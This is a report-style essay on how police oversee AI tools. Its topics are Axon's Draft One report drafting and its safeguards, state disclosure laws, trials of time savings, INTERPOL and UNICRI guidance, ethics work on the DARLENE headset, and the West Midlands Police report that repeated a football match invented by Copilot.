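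Some defaults are cautious, such as the block on felonies and arrests, but another could undermine review. When an agency creates a new type of user account, officers with that account can read transcripts and draft reports from them, but cannot watch video or hear audio until an administrator allows it. They could compare a draft with the transcript, but could not check whether the transcript was accurate.

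In spring 2025, EFF sent public records requests to dozens of agencies that it believed were using Draft One. The replies show how much practice differs:

- The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, allowed Draft One only for incidents without a criminal charge and required a disclosure at the end of each report.
- Police in Lake Havasu City, Arizona, also required a disclosure.
- Police in Campbell, California, had selected the standard acknowledgement and a standard footer that discloses the use of AI.
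- Police in Lafayette, Indiana, did not require a disclosure and could not list their AI-drafted reports.
- Police in Frederick had turned off their automatic disclosure.

Many of the reports produced under Palm Beach County's seemingly strict rule concerned mental health crises and domestic disputes. Such reports can matter a great deal to the people involved even if nobody is charged.

The journalist Tekendra Parmar also found, in reporting for Mother Jones, that many departments trying out Draft One did not disclose their use of AI. Marketplace's *Police depts. are quietly disabling AI report safeguards* (2025) points out that this can leave both prosecutors and defence lawyers unaware of it. These records show that agencies do turn safeguards off, but they do not come from a representative survey, so we cannot use them to estimate what share of agencies use the planted errors or the minimum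 change rule.

An agency's working habits can weaken a safeguard even when it is turned on. In Aurora, Colorado, a police spokesperson told Westword that officers typically copy the draft into a Word document, edit it there and transfer it to the records system. Under the current guide, officers have to sign before they copy a whole draft. An officer who worked this way would therefore confirm that they had made all necessary edits before they started editing, and Draft One could not detect any later changes.

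### The draft that disappeared

The main finding of EFF's investigation, published in July 2025, was that Draft One did not save the text it generated. Once an officer pasted the draft into a report and closed the window, the original was lost. If the report contained a false statement, nobody could tell from the records whether the software or the officer had written it. An officer accused of lying could therefore blame the software. The missing draft also left officers unable to prove that they had corrected its errors.

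Axon chose not to store the original draft. At a roundtable that EFF quotes, an Axon product manager said this was because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Another employee of the company argued that officers who use a word processor do not have to save every version either.

The comparison with a word processor is weak because a word processor does not supply the facts. With Draft One, a company's software generates the first account of what happened and the officer revises it, so that draft is evidence of what the software contributed. The worry about disclosure is easier to understand, since a defence lawyer could present an officer's harmless corrections as changes of story. But a court can deal with that argument if it has the draft, and deleting every draft also destroys the evidence of serious errors.

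EFF also criticised the audit logs. The logs recorded when an officer requested a draft, signed the acknowledgement or changed the settings, but an agency could not export a list of all its AI-drafted reports. Palm Beach County found more than 3,000 such reports only because its officers had to include the words "Draft One", which staff could search for. Axon tracked which reports used the product and gave Frederick a list on request.

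In a written reply to an inquiry, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre published in abridged form, Axon said its safeguards make the use of Draft One "visible at every stage" and keep officers involved in decisions. The claim about visibility concerns whether people can tell that an officer used AI. It does not address the complaint that they could not tell which sentences the AI had written.

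The product has since changed on both points. The May 2026 guide describes a usage report that covers every user in an agency and a setting that keeps original drafts. Axon scheduled the setting for December 2025 and links it to new legislation. It is off by default so that agencies do not start storing drafts before they have updated their policies.

When the setting is on, Draft One saves the draft as it stood before the officer inserted it into the report. It does not save later edited versions, but anyone with the first draft and the final report can compare the two. A bigger gap is that Draft One does not store the notes that an officer typed or dictated beforehand, even though it works them into the text. The audit trail shows that the officer provided some. If a saved draft states that the driver made a threatening gesture, and nobody on the recording mentions a gesture, the statement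 could have come from the officer's notes or from the software.

Saved drafts could also help reveal bias by the provider. In *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, Stanley (2026) argues that companies such as Axon have an interest in how reports portray their other products, including Tasers. He doubts that any company is slanting reports yet, but notes that outsiders know little about the models and instructions behind the drafts. Vigilant Solutions, which sold number-plate readers, showed a similar interest when it recommended in training slides that police leave the equipment out of their reports if they could. With enough saved drafts and recordings, researchers could check whether the software tends to play down Taser use.

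### What Utah and California require

Utah was the first US state to require police to disclose their use of AI in reports, and California the second, according to Kiowa County Press. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in force since 7 May 2025, requires every agency to have a policy on generative AI. A report with AI-generated content must include a disclosure, and its author must certify that they have read and reviewed it for accuracy. Utah does not require agencies to keep the AI-generated draft.

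California's law, SB 524, goes further. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 October 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. The text, in GovBuddy's *SB 524* (2025), includes these rules:

- The report must name each AI program used and carry a set sentence disclosing the use of AI.
- The officer must sign to verify that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct.
- The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the final report.
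- The agency must also keep an audit trail that identifies the person who used the AI and any footage behind the report.
- The company that supplies the software may not sell or share the agency's data, though it may use the data to improve the system.

A Californian agency that left Draft One's settings alone would break this law, because the software would not keep the first draft. The standard acknowledgement would also fall short, because it refers to the officer's belief and recollection, while the law requires the officer to verify the facts. The agency can fix both problems in the settings and put the required sentence in an automatic header or footer. But officers can delete headers and footers before they submit a report, so somebody has to check that the sentence is there.

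An agency also has to be careful about when it deletes drafts. Draft One has an option that deletes a draft once the agency has deleted all the recordings it was based on. Axon warns agencies not to use this option if they keep reports longer than videos, because it would delete the drafts too soon.

The law also addresses concerns about disclosure by providing that only the signed report, not the AI draft, is the officer's statement. This should make it harder for a lawyer to treat a software error as the officer's own earlier claim. It also makes it harder for an officer who has verified the facts to blame the software for an error in the final report.

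SB 524 sets no penalty for agencies that ignore it. It also applies only to software that drafts the narrative part of a report, so it probably doesn't cover Axon's Form One, which fills in details such as names and addresses. Form One can still make serious mistakes. In emails that Forbes obtained and Techdirt quotes, officers in Lafayette complained that it got names and number plates wrong even when they were clearly stated in the footage. One wrote that a form that used to take 30 seconds now took three minutes. Axon said the department had been testing an early version.

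Prosecutors can impose a stricter rule without waiting for legislation. In King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, the prosecutor's office told police that it would not accept narratives written with the help of AI, according to EFF. This policy overrides an agency's own settings, at least for cases it hopes to take to court.

### Whether review leaves any time saved

Police buy these tools mainly to save time, and a proper review reduces that saving. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, has suggested that Draft One could free up a quarter of an officer's time. The company has advertised a testimonial from police in Fort Collins, Colorado, that it cut report-writing time by 82%. According to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*, that figure came from officers' own estimates. KQED reports that the same department's reports took an average of 8 minutes with Draft One and 23 without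 it, a reduction of 65%.

Comparisons of how long reports take to write with and without Draft One can mislead even when the timing is accurate. Draft One blocks reports on felonies and arrests by default, so officers may be using it mostly for simple incidents, which would take less time to write up anyway.

In *No man's hand*, Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) report a randomised trial that gave some patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, access to the AI drafting tool Draft One. Across 85 officers and 755 reports, they found no significant difference in how long reports took. They also found no time saving in 6,084 reports from a full year. Ian Adams, a former police officer, had expected the software to save time.

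This result cannot rule out a small time saving, particularly as the researchers measured the time from starting a report to filing it, which may include interruptions. But a cut of 65% or 82% would have been hard to miss. The trial also tested an early version of Draft One, and newer models may produce drafts that need less correction. The trial is still the best evidence on the tool's speed, because the more favourable figures come from police departments' own estimates and comparisons.

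Police in Anchorage, Alaska, reached a similar conclusion and dropped Draft One after a three-month trial. The deputy chief said that reviewing the drafts had cut into the time officers saved by generating them, according to EFF. A study of a different tool found that the tool added 18.5 minutes per incident, according to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU).

If a careful review takes about as long as writing the report, officers save time mainly by reviewing less carefully. An agency that judges the software by hours saved would then reward the officers who check least.

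The ACLU also describes a study in which 92 senior officers, with an average of 22 years' experience of approving reports, rated 80 reports without knowing that software had drafted 20 of them. Their ratings showed no reliable difference in overall quality, but they rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy, enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th.

The accuracy result is worrying but less certain than it sounds. Its p-value was 0.038, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 4% of the time. But the reviewers rated five qualities, and if AI affected none of them and the ratings were independent, there would still be a 23% chance that at least one would show a significant difference at the usual 5% level. The study also measured how accurate the reports seemed to experienced readers, who could easily miss a wrong number plate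 in a report that read well.

The reviewers did no better than chance at telling which reports involved AI. Supervisors therefore cannot be expected to notice an undisclosed AI draft and give it extra attention. They need to be told when a report involved AI, and preferably to have the draft and the recording as well.

A more direct study would compare first drafts and final reports with the recordings. Researchers could count the factual errors in the drafts, then count how many the officers corrected, how many they missed and how many new ones they added. California's law now requires agencies to keep both the first draft and the final report. But it requires them only to identify the footage used to write a report, not to keep it, so an agency could delete the recording needed to check the two documents.

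## Training, authority and outside checks

A saved draft or an audit trail helps only if someone has the time and authority to examine it. Off switches and overrides also depend on the people using them. An officer who has never seen a headset make a mistake may not know when to doubt it, and one who expects to be disciplined for ignoring a warning may be afraid to override it. The agency has to train its staff, give them time to check the software's output and let them reject it. Someone outside the chain of command also needs access to the records, because an agency that skimps on training or staffing is unlikely to report itself.

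Time is probably the easiest of these to cut without anyone noticing. An operator and an investigator check facial searches of the Police National Database, which number about 25,000 a month. If each of them spent five minutes on every search, the checks would take about 4,200 hours a month, or 28 full-time staff working 150 hours each. Cutting each check to two minutes would free about 17 of those posts without changing the written policy.

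Authority is harder to supply because officers face worse consequences for some mistakes than for others. An officer who orders an innocent driver out of a car because of a false warning can blame the headset, but one who ignores a warning and is then attacked will have to explain that decision. A cautious officer will therefore follow the display even when it looks wrong. An agency could reduce this pressure by promising in writing not to punish officers who reasonably reject a warning, and by reviewing the warnings officers accept as closely as those they reject.

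### What INTERPOL and UNICRI ask of police chiefs

INTERPOL, the international police organisation, and UNICRI, the United Nations' crime and justice research institute, publish a voluntary toolkit on AI for police forces. The part for chiefs and senior managers, INTERPOL and UNICRI's *Organizational Roadmap* (2024), contains these tasks:

- Appoint someone to assess whether the agency needs an AI system at all and what it would cost, including training.
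- Train the people who will use the system to recognise and report its errors, even if the agency bought it ready-made.
- Keep some technical knowledge in the agency, so that staff can monitor the system and stop it if it fails.
- Appoint a "risk executive" to write a policy that names who is responsible for each risk and when to reassess it.
- Set up an oversight committee with expertise in areas such as law, ethics and public engagement.
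- Decide in advance how to measure success, and be ready to halt or withdraw a system that falls short.

A companion document, INTERPOL and UNICRI's *Principles for Responsible AI Innovation* (2024), describes what to record each time someone uses a system: the input, the model and its settings, the output, the user's name and the date. Internal or external auditors should be able to assess the system. The document also recommends that recruits learn to do police work without AI, which would help if a headset had to be switched off.

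Some training standards are high. INTERPOL and UNICRI recommend that users of facial recognition be trained forensic facial examiners, but a police force would probably struggle to put one in every camera van.

Some of the training material also needs correcting. INTERPOL and UNICRI say a facial recognition threshold of 99% means the system is 99% confident that two pictures show the same person. A similarity score is not a probability, so an officer who learned from this passage could trust a high score far too much.

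The oversight committee is supposed to be independent, but the chief sets it up within the agency, and a small force may give the whole job to one person. INTERPOL and UNICRI describe the committee as a lead adviser, so a chief could presumably ignore it. They also suggest rewarding staff for responsible practice with recognition, time off, equipment or money, and penalising those who do not comply. Their incentives do not include protection for officers who reject an AI output, though this would cost very little.

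### What agencies should tell the public

In May 2026 the UN institute UNICRI added recommendations on openness in *Transparency in action*. A police agency would tell the public which AI systems it uses and why, who supplied them, who can see the data and how long the agency keeps it. It would also name who is responsible for errors, who can decide to stop using the system and whom to contact with a complaint. Experts would get test results, costs and, "if appropriate", the operating parameters, which presumably include alert thresholds.

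People directly affected by a system should know that AI contributed to a decision and be able to request an explanation and challenge the outcome. For a driver flagged by a headset, this could mean learning which record triggered the warning and how to have it corrected.

UNICRI accept that police must keep some things secret, but want agencies to explain why and, where required, to show the withheld details to courts or independent overseers. The police chiefs who refused to reveal the threshold for searches of the Police National Database could have done this. Agencies should also write disclosure duties into their contracts, so that suppliers cannot later use confidentiality to block disclosure.

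The weakness of the advice is that it mainly aims for public trust, which an agency can gain without improving its controls. Besides the disclosures, UNICRI recommend positive stories, relatable examples and humour. Their sample sign reads, "This area is monitored with cameras modified by responsible AI". It has a code people can scan to learn more, but someone walking past cannot tell whether the cameras count crowds or recognise faces. In the experiments by Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues, explanations of any form raised people's trust, so a force that copied the friendly tone but left out the test results might well become more trusted.

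### Ethics work on the DARLENE headset

Agencies can train officers only on the controls that developers have built, and developers work to deadlines and budgets. Aidinlis (2024), in *The ‘urgencies’ of implementing an RRI approach*, describes this first-hand from DARLENE, the EU-funded project that built the adaptive police headset. He worked on the project from 2020 to 2022 in "responsible research and innovation", which means considering a technology's ethical, legal and social effects while developing it.

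The European Commission's funding rules treated ethics as a separate task, paid for through specific parts of the project such as management or legal work, so the money went to the few partners who had hired people for it. The engineers had to contribute to the project's data management strategy without an adequate budget. Aidinlis had trouble scheduling meetings with them and getting timely answers because they put their own tasks first.

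The engineers' targets were technical and numerical. When the project assessed the headset's ethical and data protection effects, some technical partners at first gave only superficial answers, which Aidinlis compares to ticking boxes. Some also resisted building privacy protections into the design because they thought the protections limited their choices. Police officers took part in workshops, but other demands on their time made it hard to involve them consistently.

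The project had some success when the ethics team found changes that also solved an engineering problem. Processing most data on the officer's own device protected privacy and made the system simpler. The ethics team worried that men of colour were overrepresented in the videos used to teach the software to recognise violence, while the engineers worried that people in the videos often blocked the camera's view of one another. Artificially rebalancing the data helped with both problems, and in some cases the software became better at detecting violence.

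This approach is sensible, but it offers little help when a safeguard has drawbacks and no technical benefit. For example, saving a record of what each officer saw would use storage and create a privacy risk without making the headset work better. Somebody would have to insist on it, and the ethics staff in DARLENE already had to keep justifying their work to their colleagues.

Aidinlis describes his own job, and an engineer might remember the same meetings differently. His account is still valuable because published tests of a headset rarely show how its designers settled such disputes. He recommends training project partners before the research begins, possibly while they are preparing the grant. The EU's current research programme may be moving the other way, since only projects with serious or complex ethical issues now get a detailed ethics review.

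### The football match that never happened

West Midlands Police, in central England, had no specialised tool or carefully designed interface when AI misled them in October 2025. The force was advising Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, a council body, on whether supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv should attend a match at Aston Villa on 6 November. On 16 October the group advised that the visiting fans should get no tickets. After strong public criticism, it asked the force for a written report so it could reconsider the advice on 24 October.

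The report stated that Maccabi's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place. In *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, a letter to the Home Secretary, the chief inspector of constabulary (Cooke, 2026) writes that someone in the force traced the claim to a search with Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant. That person called the claim "an AI hallucination", meaning a false statement that the software had made up.

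People handled the claim at every stage, and each stage lacked a check that could have stopped it or exposed its origin.

| Stage | What happened | Missing check |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Someone used Copilot while the force was still considering whether to allow AI | Authorisation of the tool |
| Drafting | The invented match went into the report | A look at a second source, such as a list of fixtures |
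| Validation | Some material bypassed the force's intelligence structure, and the commander responsible for intelligence took no part | Review by intelligence staff |
| Approval | The most senior level of the force apparently approved the report | A challenge from someone with no stake in the recommendation |
| Decision | The advisory group received the report as a basis for its fresh look | A note showing which claims came from AI |
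| Explanation | The chief constable told MPs that the force had not used AI | A log of the search, or someone who consulted it |

According to a Commons debate on 26 February 2026, published by Parallel Parliament, there was no authorisation and no cross-check. Checking the fixture would have taken about a minute. The UK Football Policing Unit, an outside body, had reviewed the force's intelligence and decisions, but its review is dated 21 October, before the force presented the written report.

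Senior officers first told MPs that the false match came from a Google search. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, later wrote to apologise and said that it came from Copilot, according to Sky Sports' *Police chief apologises for erroneous Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban evidence*. A log of the user's name, the query and the answer, like the one INTERPOL and UNICRI describe, could have quickly identified the source.

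The group had already advised the ban eight days before receiving the report, and the force had real grounds to treat the match as high-risk, so the chatbot alone cannot be blamed for the ban. Cooke also found several errors that came from exaggerating or confusing other sources. The report accused Maccabi fans of throwing members of the public into a river in Amsterdam, whereas Dutch police described one Maccabi supporter being thrown into a canal. It put the number of Dutch officers deployed at 5,000, but the Dutch commanders told inspectors that the number was 1,200 and that they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris.

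Copilot may have contributed to more than the invented match. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) refers to confidential evidence that some of the force's key claims about Amsterdam also began with a Copilot query. Senior officers then repeated the false information to the advisory group and to MPs. The committee does not say which Amsterdam claims it means, so outsiders cannot tell how far the software shaped the force's case.

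Cooke found no evidence that antisemitism played a part in the recommendation and attributed the one-sided case to confirmation bias. This fits the Dutch experiment, in which officers trusted AI advice more when it matched their instincts. Officers who already thought the visiting fans were dangerous had little reason to question one more item that seemed to support their view. A reviewer who had not yet taken a side might have questioned it, even if a warning label on the chatbot might not have prompted the officers to do so.

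The visiting fans had no control over any of this. The force consulted representatives of the local Jewish community only after recommending the ban, although a regional representative of a Jewish security charity had warned that it would feel like an attack on the community. Earlier consultation would have given the force a reason to recheck its evidence, though it might not have exposed the invented match.

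### Whether people can do the checking at all

Anyone at West Midlands Police could have checked the football match by looking it up, but other checks may be beyond the people responsible for them, however good their training. Supervisors in one study did no better than chance at telling which police reports involved AI, and explanations made retired officers trust a crime forecast more without improving their decisions. An officer at a traffic stop has a few seconds to judge a warning and cannot see the data behind it.

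Promising a check that people cannot carry out can be worse than having none. A police force can answer criticism of a flawed tool by pointing to the person who reviews its output, as the Home Office did when the bias in facial searches became public. The promise makes the tool easier to defend and shifts the blame for its errors to whoever was on duty. Aidinlis describes a similar danger in research, where ethics work can become a "societal fix" that gives controversial projects legitimacy.

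One remedy is to make the agency show, before it buys the tool, that the software suits the task and that its staff catch enough of the errors under realistic conditions. A body outside the police would then examine the evidence and decide in public. Without such evidence, the agency would have to justify the tool as if nobody were checking its results. That would be hard for facial searches at the looser settings that gave Black women so many false matches.

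People who think oversight can work reasonably reply that its failures often come from poor design. An agency can test improvements such as separate reviews or clearer scores.

The tests can be small, but they must be staged because real errors are too rare. If a force slipped 30 false alerts into its reviewers' normal work and they caught all 30, it could be about 95% confident that they would miss fewer than one in ten similar alerts. The result would not apply to harder alerts, such as those that mistake a man for his brother, or to a tired team at night, so the test would have to include both.

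A police force that trusts its reviewers should be willing to test them before it buys a tool. Officers who check a drafted report against a recording at a desk would probably pass if they had enough time, but passing seems much less likely when they have to judge a headset's danger warnings during a traffic stop.

### Inspecting without waiting for a scandal

The outside checks on West Midlands Police eventually worked. Cooke and his inspectors obtained about 200 documents and interviewed 20 people. His letter came out on 14 January 2026, 82 days after the advisory group received the false report and 69 days after the match at Aston Villa. The Home Secretary said the same day that she had no confidence in the chief constable (The Irish Times, *UK home secretary has ‘no confidence’ in police chief*, 2026). He had left the post by the time the MPs published their report in February.

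This took an unusual amount of attention. The Home Secretary had commissioned the inspection, and a newspaper had asked the Dutch police whether they recognised the claims. The Home Affairs Committee does not ordinarily examine the operational decisions of individual forces but made an exception because of the public interest. Even then, the force did not give the committee the full risk assessment when first asked. Chief inspectors also do not investigate the conduct of individual officers. That is the job of the Independent Office for Police Conduct (2026), which announced an investigation in January and wrote to the committee about it in late August.

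Parliament is not going to hold an inquiry when a headset wrongly flags a driver, and regulators may not hear of the problem either, since they often depend on the police to tell them. The UK's data protection regulator learned of the bias in facial searches more than a year after police chiefs did. The biometrics commissioner, William Webster, has asked whether the government's planned oversight body will have enough resources. A body with the power to seek injunctions will rarely use it if it has no staff to find the cases.

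Random inspection would cover people who never knew they had grounds to complain. An inspector with direct access to the records could, for example, pick 50 AI-assisted stops a year at random from one force. If officers had mishandled 5% of such stops, the sample would have a 92% chance of including at least one mishandled stop. The inspector would need to choose a few cases every month, because forces such as Essex and Dorset normally delete camera footage within 31 days.
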